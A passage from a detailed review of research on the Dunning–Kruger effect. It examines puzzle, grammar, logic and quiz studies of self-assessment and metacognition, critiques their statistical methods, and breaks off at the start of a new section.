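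### Ninety puzzles in Edinburgh

McIntosh and colleagues designed their study of pattern puzzles to test for both. It was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. The final sample, tested at the University of Edinburgh in 2022, consisted of 126 current students and 25 graduates, with an average age of 24.

Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing, and participants chose between two candidates to complete it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds, but the candidates stayed until the person chose one. Everyone first solved 48 puzzles without rating their confidence, which gave a measure of skill independent of the answers they later rated. They then solved 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh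 students and their score on the 90 puzzles, where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect.

The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared. The more skilled people were on the first 48 puzzles, the lower their signed error was on the other 90, with a correlation of −.57 for rank and −.43 for score. On average, people overestimated their rank, placing themselves at 58, but underestimated their score, guessing 62.4 when they got 77.5 (equivalent to about 89% right). The strongest therefore underestimated their scores by more than the weakest overestimated theirs. The average on the first 48 puzzles was only 55.8, and McIntosh and colleagues suggest that participants hadn't noticed how much they had improved with practice.

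The table gives the correlations with the metacognitive measures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | With d′ on the 90 puzzles | With skill on the first 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | .66 (.50 to .80) | .50 (.37 to .62) |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) | −.13 (−.29 to .05) | −.12 (−.28 to .05) |
| Metacognitive bias | .30 (.13 to .45) | .36 (.21 to .51) |

Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but by about as much as their weaker grasp of the puzzles would predict. There was no sign that they made worse use of the information they had. They were also less confident than strong solvers, even after adjusting for how often they were right.

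After wrong answers, everyone was about equally unsure, with average ratings below 2.5. After right answers, strong solvers were much more confident, but the weakest were barely more confident than the strongest had been after wrong ones. The weakest solvers mainly lacked confidence in their right answers, which is almost the reverse of the popular picture of people who can't see that they are wrong.

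McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, had already suggested that the poorest performers may often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures, without being overconfident or deluded. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports the same combination for knowledge about Covid.

*Metacognition during unfamiliar face matching* (2022) reports a related result for judging photographs of strangers' faces. More competent people showed a larger gap between their confidence when right and when wrong. But a smaller gap could mean either that people had less information to judge from or that they used it less well. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and found that the gap grows a great deal when the same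 kind of task becomes easier.

### Does poorer insight cause the overestimation?

Weak solvers could have poorer insight but overestimate themselves for another reason. McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis, which splits the relationship between two variables into routes through other variables, to test whether poorer insight explains the overestimation. They examined the relationship between skill on the first 48 puzzles and signed error on the other 90, with possible routes through performance on the 90 puzzles, sensitivity, efficiency and bias. A negative route contributes to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and a positive one reduces it.

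The researchers first fitted a model with all four routes and then dropped the weak ones.

| | Rank, all routes | Rank, reduced | Score, all routes | Score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −.54 | −.54 | −.29 | −.30 |
| Through performance | −.69 | −.68 | −.17 | −.45 |
| Through the metacognitive measures | +.15 | +.14 | −.12 | +.15 |

The result for rank is consistent, with performance producing the whole pattern and the metacognitive measures having a slight effect in the opposite direction. For score, the result depends on which routes the model includes. With all four routes, the metacognitive measures account for about two fifths of the pattern, though the estimate is very uncertain (−.32 to .08). When McIntosh and colleagues dropped efficiency and bias, the route through sensitivity changed from −.11 to +.15. This is probably because efficiency is sensitivity divided by d′,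 and d′ is almost the same thing as performance, so a model that includes all three has trouble separating their effects. The score data therefore don't support the dual-burden account, but they are also weak evidence against it.

The route through performance also needs careful interpretation. A higher score automatically lowers the signed error unless the estimate rises to match. In this study, estimates rose only weakly with performance (correlations of .43 for rank and .47 for score), so performance was bound to dominate. McIntosh and colleagues accept this and treat it as a form of regression to the mean. A supporter of the dual-burden account could answer that people's failure to adjust their estimates is what needs explaining.

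The model also fits a single effect for each metacognitive measure across all participants. Good insight should lower the estimates of people who are doing badly and raise those of people who are doing well. A single coefficient averages these opposite effects and may be near zero even if both are real.

An earlier experiment avoided some of these difficulties by controlling performance directly. In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) asked people to point at a dot or, after a delay, at the place where it had been, and to judge after every attempt whether they had hit it. As with the puzzles, the researchers measured skill beforehand. Less skilled people judged their hits and misses less well, but in a path analysis this contributed little to the pattern.

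The researchers then adjusted the difficulty for each person. McIntosh and Della Sala explain in The Psychologist that less accurate people got bigger dots and more accurate people got smaller ones, so everyone hit them about half the time. Less skilled people were still worse at telling hits from misses, but they didn't overestimate themselves more than skilled people did, so poorer insight doesn't produce the pattern by itself.

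But a hit rate of one half is a special case. Suppose one person judges 90% of their attempts correctly and another only 60%, and each is equally accurate about hits and misses. The table shows how many hits each would report.

| True hit rate | Reported by the person who is 90% accurate | Reported by the person who is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 56% |

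When people hit half the time, their mistakes about hits and misses cancel out, so their insight has no effect on the total. When they hit 20% of the time, poor insight makes them greatly overestimate their total. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that unskilled people are blind to their failures in particular, because such people would still have overestimated themselves at 50%. It doesn't show that insight is irrelevant when people mostly fail, and McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues concluded that metacognitive differences can contribute to the pattern but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

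Like golf, which Kruger and Dunning excluded, pointing may also be a task to which the dual-burden account does not apply.

### A comparison that AIC does not allow

In the puzzle study, McIntosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that was not in their registered plan. They fitted a model with only the route through performance and compared it with the reduced models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

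AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the likelihood, how probable the model makes the data. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of 2 is a common threshold for preferring one model. The performance-only model's AIC was lower by 2,885 for rank and 1,433 for score. The researchers called this "decisive" and took it as strong evidence for an account with no role for metacognition.

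However, AIC can only compare models of the same data, and these models appear to cover different data. A path model has to account for the values of every variable on its routes as well as the final outcome. Removing a route and its variable leaves the model with 151 fewer values to explain, which lowers its AIC whether or not the variable mattered.

| | AIC for rank | AIC for score |
|---|---|---|
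| All four routes | 6,902 | 7,014 |
| Reduced model | 5,633 (without efficiency) | 4,291 (without efficiency and bias) |
| Performance only | 2,748 | 2,858 |

Each variable that leaves the model lowers the AIC by between about 1,270 and 1,440. This is close to what one variable should contribute by itself. If the ranks run evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation σ is 28.9, and fitting a bell curve to n = 151 of them adds

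n × (ln(2πσ²) + 1) = 151 × 9.56 ≈ 1,440

to the AIC. Overlap with the other variables makes the real figure somewhat smaller.

The published tests of fit support the same conclusion. For score, the four-route and one-route models each have one degree of freedom, which here means each rules out one possible relationship. If the researchers had kept all the variables and set three routes to zero, the one-route model would have had at least three more degrees of freedom than the four-route model.

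The huge AIC differences therefore don't show whether metacognition matters. A fair comparison would keep every variable in both models and fix the metacognitive routes at zero in one of them. The performance-only models fit their own three variables well, which shows that performance is enough to connect skill with signed error, but not that metacognition plays no role. The same problem undermines using AIC to choose the reduced models over the full ones. This matters most for score, where that choice reversed the sign of the metacognitive route. The estimates for rank don't depend on AIC and remain the best evidence in the path analysis.

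### How well 90 answers measure efficiency

Cara's efficiency was twice Dev's because of how they rated three right answers and three wrong ones. A measure this sensitive to a few ratings needs a lot of data. Rahnev found that when people repeated a perception task on another day, their efficiency ratios correlated at only .23 when each estimate used 100 answers, and at .42 when it used 400. Rahnev recommends at least 400 answers per person for studies of individual differences, and McIntosh and colleagues had 90 per person. The average participant got only about 10 wrong, so the estimates for strong solvers rest on very few mistakes.

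Within a single session, the ratio may be more dependable. Rahnev found correlations above .83 between estimates from odd and even trials with samples of 100. But *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) made a similar comparison across a much wider range of experiments and found correlations of .6 or less when there were fewer than 400 answers. Rahnev suspects that some of those experiments mixed different conditions, which would lower the correlations.

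The ratio is also unstable when d′ is small, because dividing by a number near zero produces extreme values. McIntosh and colleagues removed six people with very high ratios, all of whom had low d′. Removing them is unlikely to have hidden a deficit among weak solvers, since their ratios suggested excellent insight. But in Guggenmos's simulations, the ratio usually falls towards zero as people approach pure guessing, even though all the simulated people judge themselves equally well. This would make weak solvers look less efficient than they are.

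At higher levels of skill, Guggenmos found that the ratio instead fell by about 0.08 for each extra point of d′, even when the two figures came from different answers. Guggenmos notes that if this fall is a fault in the measure, it could hide a real tendency for skilled people to judge themselves more efficiently.

A rough calculation shows how much the drift could hide. In Guggenmos's data, about 95% of people had ratios between 0 and 1.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. If d′ had a standard deviation of 0.8 among the Edinburgh participants, the drift alone would give a correlation of about −.16, so the observed −.13 would mean that efficiency and skill were essentially unrelated. But allowing for the drift would also raise the top of the interval from .05 to about .2, and correcting for noise in both measures would raise it to somewhere between .25 and .5, depending on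 which reliability figures are right. The study found no sign that unskilled people use their information worse, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

The estimation method may also have made people look more alike. For each person, the software first assumed that meta-d′ was near their d′, then adjusted it to fit the ratings. This assumption was loose, but it matters most when the ratings provide little information, as with someone who made three or four mistakes. It will tend to keep such a person's ratio nearer to 1.

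### What a rating of 2.3 means

The weakest solvers got barely more than half their answers right, about what they would have got by guessing. Yet their average confidence was 2.3, just below the middle of the scale. A critic could say that it should have been near 1, and that the gap is the Dunning–Kruger effect.

McIntosh and colleagues reply that the strongest solvers also gave their wrong answers an average rating of 2.3. They argue that because strong solvers know when they are unsure, 2.3 is how people express uncertainty on this scale. Participants may have kept 1 for answers they believed were wrong. The instructions also asked people to use the whole scale, so someone guessing throughout might have spread their ratings over all four numbers and averaged about 2.5.

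The comparison with strong solvers has weaknesses, though. Some of their mistakes will be slips or misread patterns that they felt sure of, and these raise the average rating. If so, 2.3 is higher than the rating strong solvers give when they know they are unsure, and the weakest solvers should have gone lower. The benchmark is also based on few mistakes, because the best solvers made few.

This scale can't settle the dispute. Fleming and Lau note that a rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, whereas a researcher can check a rating of 70% by counting how often such answers are right. McIntosh and colleagues can show that weak solvers were less confident than strong ones, but not that their confidence was as low as it should have been. Their other scale, for estimating the whole score, did have a fixed meaning, since 0 stood for guessing. The weakest solvers overestimated themselves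 on that scale, but it records a global estimate, with all the ambiguity that the confidence ratings were supposed to remove.

### Students, and puzzles with two answers

Everyone in the sample had been to university, and nearly all the current students were at Edinburgh. Participants' skill at the puzzles ranged from near guessing to near perfect, so the study tests whether insight depends on skill at the task, but it can't show whether insight depends on education or general ability.

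The choice of puzzle also limits what the Edinburgh study can show, because with only two options, even someone who understands nothing will get about half right. In the dot example, poor insight stops inflating people's estimates at that score. The Edinburgh study has no equivalent of the bottom quarter of students in the 1999 study, who got almost every card problem wrong.

The grids also offer few chances to apply a familiar but mistaken rule. A weak solver who can't find the pattern will usually feel unsure, because nothing suggests an answer. McIntosh and colleagues accept that people who consistently follow a wrong rule may be both incompetent and confident, and treat them as special cases. Dunning describes one such case, compound-interest questions on which people also rated their confidence in each answer. How rare these cases are depends on how many of the skills people care about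 involve tempting mistakes, as grammar and logic do.

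## Grammar and logic tests with 7,000 people

McIntosh and colleagues found no sign that weak puzzle solvers use their information badly, but they tested only 151 people, on puzzles with few tempting wrong answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, gave each of the 1999 grammar and logic tests to about 3,500 people. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that low scorers are worse at judging their own answers.

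### A sensible person with limited information

Jansen and colleagues began with a mathematical model of someone who estimates their score as reasonably as they can. This person starts with a belief about their ability, called a prior. They take the test and form a belief about whether each answer was right. They then combine these beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

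The model takes the chance of a right answer from a formula that exam designers use:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the person's ability and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Each question had five options, so the researchers adjusted the formula to give someone who knows nothing a 20% chance.

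The prior alone is enough to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Suppose two people both expect to get 60% of the questions right, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already answered 20 such questions and got 12 right. They then take a 20-question test and correctly judge which of their answers are right. One gets 5 right, making 17 out of 40 with the prior included, and so estimates a score of 8.5 out of 20. The other gets 15 right, making 27 out of 40, and estimates 13.5. The first person has overestimated by 3.5 questions and the second has underestimated by 1.5, although neither misjudged a single answer. A more optimistic prior would raise both estimates. This is close to the noise-plus-bias account, except that here reasonable caution pulls the estimates towards the middle.

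In both the example and the model, people use a prior to estimate their scores. This is odd, because someone who knew exactly which answers were right could count them. Caution makes sense if the question is "How good am I at grammar?", but Jansen and colleagues asked people how many of the 20 questions they had got right. A prior should affect that estimate only if people are unsure about their answers.

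The last part of the model supplies this uncertainty. The error rate ε (epsilon) is the probability that a person is wrong about whether an answer was right:

chance of thinking an answer is right = (1 − ε) × chance that it is right + ε × chance that it is wrong

When ε is 0, people always know whether their answers are right, and when it is 0.5, they are only guessing. At 0.2, someone with 5 right answers will count 7 on average, and someone with 15 will count 13. At 0.4, they will count 9 and 11. Because the person in the model knows these judgements are unreliable, they also rely more on the prior, which brings the two estimates even closer together. Changing the centre of the prior moves the line of estimates up or down, while raising ε flattens it.

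### One error rate for everyone, or a falling one

Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of the model. In the first, everyone has the same ε, so the weak are no worse than the strong at judging their answers. In the second, which represents the dual-burden account, ε falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ 20)

The two versions make nearly the same predictions except at very low and very high scores, so only a large study could tell them apart. The researchers calculated from pilot data that about 4,000 people per test would be enough to favour the second version in more than 80% of simulated studies. They registered the sample size and the rules for excluding participants in advance.

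The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Participants earned $2 for the grammar test or $3 for the logic test, and afterwards estimated how many questions they had got right. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on the instructions, finished in under five minutes or shared an internet address with another participant. Anyone could take both tests, so the number of different people may be well below 7,000. Participants scored about three questions lower than the Cornell students in the 1999 study.

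| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimate | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Best constant ε | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Falling ε, for a score of 5 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Falling ε, for a score of 15 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Advantage of falling ε (BIC) | 29 | 49 |

The version with a falling error rate did better on both tests by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which resembles the AIC that McIntosh and colleagues used but penalises extra complexity more heavily in large samples. The penalty for adding α was about 8 points, while the better fit improved the score by 37 points for grammar and 57 for logic. The comparison is fair because both versions predict the same data. A quadratic curve also fitted better than a straight line on both tests, as in the British data on children's abilities.

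When Jansen and colleagues then sorted participants into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done, the two versions became almost impossible to tell apart. The graphs that researchers had argued over for two decades therefore could not have shown which version was right.

### What a 1% improvement means

With 3,500 people, a tiny difference can be statistically decisive. The version of the model with a falling error rate had 1.0% less total squared error than the constant version for grammar and 1.6% less for logic. The typical gap between the model's prediction and a person's estimate shrank from 3.76 to 3.74 questions for grammar and from 3.97 to 3.94 for logic. These figures imply that the constant version explains about 8% of the variation in people's estimates of their grammar scores and the falling version about 9%. For logic, the shares are about 4% and 5.5%. The gains are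 smaller than the 2 to 4% that Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed as the minimum worth caring about.

The difference in insight is also modest. According to the fitted values, someone who scores 5 on the grammar test correctly judges whether they got an item right on about 11.5 of the 20 items, and someone who scores 15 does so on about 12.5. Both are poor at it, since guessing would give about 10. The gap on the logic test is 1.5 items.

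The effect is largest among the lowest scorers. If the extra bend in the line is roughly quadratic and scores follow a bell curve, a person two standard deviations below average would overestimate their score by about 8 questions. The bend would account for about 1 of those questions, and the rest would come from the line being nearly flat for everyone.

Three features of the study make even this modest deficit uncertain.

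Participants did not rate individual answers, so Jansen and colleagues inferred ε, the rate at which people misjudge their answers, from how estimates of total scores changed with actual scores. They point out that changing the width of the prior has almost the same effect as changing ε. In their example, people who misjudge 35% of their answers give nearly the same estimates as people who never misjudge an answer but hold their prior belief twice as firmly. That is why the title refers to "insensitivity to evidence". Low scorers may be worse at spotting mistakes or more reluctant to change their minds about themselves, and these data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

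The same 20 questions also determined a person's score and their ε. If two people each guess on eight questions and believe all eight guesses are right, one might get four right by luck and misjudge the other four. The other might get none right, and so score lower and misjudge all eight. Their insight is the same, but ε appears to fall as the score rises. The researchers could have reduced this problem by sorting people on half the questions and measuring their errors on the other half, and others still could because the data are public.

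Finally, someone who knows nothing will average 4 out of 20 by guessing among five options, so differences among the lowest scores are mostly luck. As with Gignac's lowest scorers, this flattens the line however good people's judgement is. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 1 person in 20 on the grammar test and 1 in 12 on the logic test scored 4 or less. People who weren't trying would also get these scores. The instruction check and the five-minute limit will have removed some of them, but the average grammar participant took 20 minutes, so a careless one could easily have stayed in.

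An earlier conference paper on the model, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reported two experiments that gave "only weak support" for a link between skill and self-judgement. The larger study found the link on two different tests, so a small real deficit is more likely than none. But ε combines how much people know about an answer with how well they use that knowledge, whereas metacognitive efficiency separates the two. Weak solvers in Edinburgh also judged their answers less well, by about as much as their weaker grasp of the puzzles predicted, and one would expect a falling ε from such people.

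### Do low scorers doubt their own estimates?

People can overestimate their score and still suspect that the estimate is wrong. To test for this, researchers ask people to rate how confident they are in their estimate, a rating called a *second-order judgement*.

In *Unskilled but Aware*, Miller and Geraci (2011) asked students to predict their exam marks and rate their confidence in the predictions. Weaker students overestimated their marks more but were less confident in their predictions. Miller and Geraci concluded that weak students may be partly aware that their self-knowledge is limited.

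Händel and Fritzsche (2015), in *Unskilled but subjectively aware*, found the same after an exam, when students had seen the questions. The 196 education students estimated how many of the 32 questions they had answered correctly and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, used much the same method with 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates, after a quiz that counted for a tenth of their course grade.

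| | Quarter | Score (%) | Estimate (%) | Confidence in estimate (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education exam | Bottom | 48.9 | 57.7 | 3.0 |
| | Top | 88.7 | 76.9 | 3.4 |
| Health quiz | Bottom | 46.9 | 71.0 | 3.2 |
| | Top | 88.8 | 86.2 | 3.9 |

The weakest students were less sure of their estimates in both studies, but only by about half a point, and their average rating was still at or above the middle of the scale. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* (Karaca, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) followed up Miller and Geraci's work and found a less consistent difference. In an online course with 110 students, the bottom two quarters were less confident than the third quarter, but not significantly less confident than the top one. In an in-person class of 66, confidence did not differ significantly between the quarters.

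Weak students' lower confidence in their estimates may not show that they are aware of their errors. *Unskilled and unaware?* (2024), a study of physics students, cites earlier evidence that people of all abilities are less sure of estimates near the middle of a scale than of very high or very low ones. Weak students tend to guess middling marks, so they would report less confidence even if they had no idea they were wrong.

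As a better test of awareness, Coutinho and colleagues checked whether students were less confident when their errors were larger, as they should be if they know when their estimates are unreliable. This was true in the top quarter, but in the bottom quarter the students with the largest errors were the most confident. The researchers took this as support for the dual-burden account. According to the physics study, Händel and Dresel (2018), in *Confidence in performance judgment accuracy*, had found a similar reversal among 266 undergraduates.

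A simpler explanation for the reversal is that students at every level feel more confident about higher estimates. Suppose two students both score 47, and one hesitantly guesses 60 while the other confidently guesses 85. The more confident student has made the larger error. If two other students both score 89, and one hesitantly guesses 75 while the other confidently guesses 88, the more confident student has made the smaller error. The same habit can therefore look like poor insight among low scorers and good insight among high scorers.

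The rest of Coutinho and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In every quarter, confidence rose with the size of the estimate. In the third quarter, where people erred in both directions, confidence was unrelated to the size of the error. In the bottom quarter, the estimate explained 12% of the variation in confidence and the error only 6%. In *Metacognitive awareness as measured by second-order judgements*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2021) studied university students among whom low scorers did not overestimate themselves more than high scorers did. Coutinho and colleagues report that larger errors went with lower confidence in that sample. The same habit would produce this result if few students overestimated themselves by much.

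In the physics study, 1,598 students in three courses at an American university predicted their mark just before each of three exams and estimated it again just after, instead of rating their confidence. On all three exams in the first course, the weakest quarter reduced their errors by more points than the strongest quarter did. They learned something from taking the exam, like the students in Nuhfer's data who lowered their guesses after reading the science questions.

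The study nevertheless counted the weakest students as less aware, because fewer of them came within 5 points of their mark or at least halved their original error. That standard favours strong students, since someone who starts 4 points off meets it without changing anything, while someone who starts 24 points off has to improve by 12. But in the second course, the quarters of the class differed significantly on only one of the three exams.

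None of these measures shows that low scorers know they overestimated. Students who knew would presumably have given a lower estimate. The ratings show at most a vague sense of uncertainty, which is compatible with both sides of the argument.

### Wrong answers that look right

If unskilled people fail to notice their mistakes, they should be most likely to miss the ones that look like good answers. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, tested this with seven trick questions. One was: "A farmer had 15 sheep and all but eight died. How many are left?" The tempting answer is 7 and the right one is 8. The participants, 169 women at a university in Abu Dhabi, answered the questions and then estimated how many they had got right.

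| Quarter | People | Right answers | Tempting wrong answers | Right plus tempting | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 70 | 0.56 | 4.21 | 4.77 | 4.81 |
| Second | 50 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 4.82 | 4.94 |
| Third | 37 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 5.35 | 4.68 |
| Top | 12 | 4.25 | 1.67 | 5.92 | 5.25 |

In the lower two quarters, the average estimate almost equals the number of right answers plus the number of tempting wrong ones, as the dual-burden account predicts if people count every answer that looked sensible. But estimates were close to 5 out of 7 in every quarter, which is also what people would have said if they had assumed a typical mark of about 70%. Within the bottom quarter, the combined number of right and tempting wrong answers explained only 6% of the variation in individual estimates.

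Coutinho and colleagues also report that tempting errors predicted overestimation more strongly than other errors did, with coefficients of 1.00 and 0.84 across the whole group. Every error lowers the score by one question, so it raises overestimation by one question unless the person lowers their estimate. The coefficients therefore mean that people took nothing off their estimates for a tempting error and about 0.16 of a question for any other kind. The 0.84 coefficient has a standard error of 0.09, so the difference between the two kinds of error is suggestive at best. There is stronger evidence that people hardly noticed either kind of error.

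The test's reliability was only .36, so luck did much to decide which quarter people landed in, and the comparison between quarters is even less secure. The best performers also overestimated their scores, by a whole question out of seven, and their estimates were barely higher than anyone else's. The evidence is stronger that tempting questions mislead nearly everyone than that weak reasoners are especially bad at spotting them.

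Asking people whether each answer is right can also make them look more overconfident than they are. In Händel and Fritzsche's second study, 115 education students said after each of 32 questions whether they thought their answer was right. The bottom quarter got 32% right and said "yes" to 57% of their answers, while the top quarter got 65% right and said "yes" to 72%. But when the students estimated their totals at the end, the group as a whole guessed 45%, slightly below its actual score of 47%. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer can reasonably say "yes" to all of them and still expect to score 60%.

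In May 2026, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien presented a similar study in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, in which 383 undergraduates took a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. The weakest solvers of the Edinburgh puzzles, by contrast, had low confidence throughout, perhaps because English, unlike the grids, has familiar wrong rules to follow. If so, the 2026 result would support the dual-burden account for subjects where plausible mistakes are common, as does Dunning's example of compound interest. The published summary gives no figures, so the size of the difference between weak and strong students is unknown.

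### Are the most able the most overconfident?

All these researchers ask how much more the unskilled overestimate themselves than the skilled do. Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, and David de Meza, of the London School of Economics, think the skilled overestimate themselves more.

In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (2026), Dawson and de Meza propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal. They compare it to the peacock's tail, which is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry a large one. High self-belief leads people into mistakes, but it does less harm to able people. For example, complete self-belief is likely to make a novice driver crash, but not a near-expert. Able people also gain more from being thought able, because they can use the opportunities that follow. Others can therefore learn something about people's ability from their self-belief,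 even though everyone exaggerates. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, de Meza says that loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one values equal gains, limits the harm from overconfidence without removing it, so the signal remains believable.

If able people have the most to gain from high self-belief, they should be the most overconfident. In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), Dawson and de Meza argue that the usual analysis hides this because low scorers have often just been unlucky. They recommend grouping people by their estimates instead of their scores. They reanalysed a replication with several thousand participants using this idea and a method meant to treat randomness in scores and estimates equally. People with high expectations did better on the test and were also more overconfident. Dawson and de Meza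 do not name the replication, but the one by Jansen and colleagues fits the description.

Grouping people by their estimates removes the effect of luck in the scores, because lucky and unlucky people are then equally likely to be in each group. But estimates contain noise too, so grouping by them distorts the results in the opposite direction. Someone in an unusually optimistic mood ends up in the high-estimate group and is bound to look overconfident there.

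This reversed distortion is strong in Jansen and colleagues' data. Their model's errors imply that estimates and scores correlated at only about .28 for grammar and .20 for logic. In grammar, people who guessed 16 would therefore have scored about 11 on average, an overestimate of 5 questions, while people who guessed 9 would have scored a little over 9. If estimates and scores had been unrelated, the people who guessed 16 would have overestimated by even more.

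Treating the randomness in scores and in estimates equally is a strong assumption. One simple way to do it is to divide the standard deviation of the estimates by that of the scores and use the result as the slope. This gives 3.91 ÷ 3.40 = 1.15 for grammar and 4.05 ÷ 3.59 = 1.13 for logic. A slope above 1 means that overconfidence rises with ability, as Dawson and de Meza report. But this calculation doesn't use the correlation between estimates and scores. It would give the same 1.15 for grammar if people's estimates were unrelated to their scores, provided the estimates varied as much.

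A more direct test of whether skilled people overestimate themselves more uses the average estimate at each level of lasting skill. Noise in the estimates cancels out within each level, so only luck in the scores needs correcting. On a 20-question test, the variance due to luck is 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*) for a person whose chance of a right answer is *p*, which can't exceed 5. The variance of the actual scores was 11.6 for grammar and 12.9 for logic.

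| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average estimate for each extra question right | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Largest share of the variation in scores that luck can explain | 43% | 39% |
| Rise in average estimate for each extra question of lasting skill, at most | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The most able people would be the most overconfident only if the last row were above 1, which would require luck to explain more than two thirds of the variation in the grammar scores and more than three quarters in the logic scores. The implied correlations are approximate, but the rounding error is far too small to change this result. A bad day that lowered every answer would not count as luck in this calculation, though people could notice they were having one.

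If Dawson and de Meza used these data, their reversal of the Dunning–Kruger pattern comes from how they treated noise in the estimates. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (2017), Feld, Sauermann and De Grip sorted students by their earlier grades, which weakened the pattern without reversing it.

The University of Bath quotes Dawson as saying that "the apparent pattern disappears" once the statistical problems are gone. In Jansen and colleagues' data, the pattern shrinks but remains. Dawson and de Meza are right, though, that the people who claim the highest scores overestimate themselves the most. People with so little information about their scores would be most accurate if they guessed close to the average. Grammar estimates made that way would have had a standard deviation of about 1 question, but the actual figure was 3.9. Most of the variation in people's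 estimates reflects their general confidence or chance, rather than how well they did.

The signalling theory could still be true without this evidence. For confidence to be a useful signal, able people only need to be somewhat more confident than others, and on both tests they were. But the signal was weak. On the grammar test, people who claimed seven more right answers than others had actually got, on average, fewer than two more.

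## What the least informed think they know about politics and Covid

Commentators often use the Dunning–Kruger effect to explain why some people hold strong views on subjects they know little about. In the University of Michigan's *The Psychological Quirk That Explains Why You Love Donald Trump*, Dunning argues that the problem with voters is less their ignorance than their failure to notice it. *A pandemic of the overconfident*, from a journalist's newsletter called The Why Axis, applies the idea to people who think Covid vaccines contain microchips. It places them on "Mt. Stupid", the point on a popular graph where knowledge is low and confidence is highest.

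This explanation works only if people who hold such views know less than others, are more confident than their knowledge justifies, and hold the views partly because of that confidence. The graph also shows poorly informed people as more confident than well-informed people, which even the 1999 study did not find. Its participants in the bottom quarter rated themselves lower than those in the top quarter did.

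### Covid-scepticism in Britain

In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (October 2026), McIntosh, Claydon, Booth and Della Sala tested this explanation on 537 UK adults, recruited in January 2022 to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated 46 statements, such as that Covid vaccines can alter a person's DNA, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Their ratings gave a scepticism score from −1 (full acceptance of the mainstream account) to +1 (full rejection). Participants then answered 30 true-or-false questions about biology, past diseases and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("very confident").

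The researchers left Covid out of the quiz to avoid a problem in an earlier study. In 2018, Motta, Callaghan and Sylvester reported that opponents of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine knew the least about autism. But one question in their autism test was about the discredited link between autism and that vaccine, so the test partly measured opposition to the vaccine.

Sceptics did know less, scoring 12.5 percentage points lower on the quiz for each extra point of scepticism. Scepticism explained 7% of the variation in scores, which implies a correlation of about −.27. The link was strongest for doubts about vaccines and belief in conspiracies, and very weak for doubts about government policy. Among people with similar views on vaccines and transmission, those who doubted the policies knew slightly more.

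People who knew less were also less confident. The researchers measured confidence as metacognitive bias, which adjusts for how often people are right, and it correlated .26 with knowledge. Sceptics were slightly less sure of their answers, with a correlation of −.12 between scepticism and confidence. Their lower knowledge explains most of this, since scepticism correlated −.27 with knowledge and −.27 × .26 is −.07. Adjusting for knowledge leaves a correlation of about −.05, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Sceptics were therefore about as confident as other people with the same knowledge.

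This counts against the idea that sceptics are unusually sure of their scientific knowledge. But the fitted line puts the lowest scorer, who got 28% right, at a confidence of 2.0 ("a little confident"), which may still be too high, as with the weakest solvers of the Edinburgh puzzles. The quiz also didn't measure confidence in the views themselves, and a person can be unsure whether mosquitoes spread Zika but certain that the Covid vaccine is dangerous.

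The researchers list other limits. Only 21 people, or 4% of the sample, scored on the sceptical side of the scale, and only two scored above 0.5, so the results describe differences among people who mostly accepted the mainstream account. The quiz covered science but not politics or institutions. People were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether ignorance leads to scepticism or the reverse. The researchers suspect that distrust matters more than overconfidence, but they did not measure trust. They also could not calculate metacognitive sensitivity or efficiency, because the quiz did not meet the assumptions of signal detection. That makes it hard to interpret the finding that sceptics' confidence differed less between right and wrong answers.

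### Seven out of ten in Monaco

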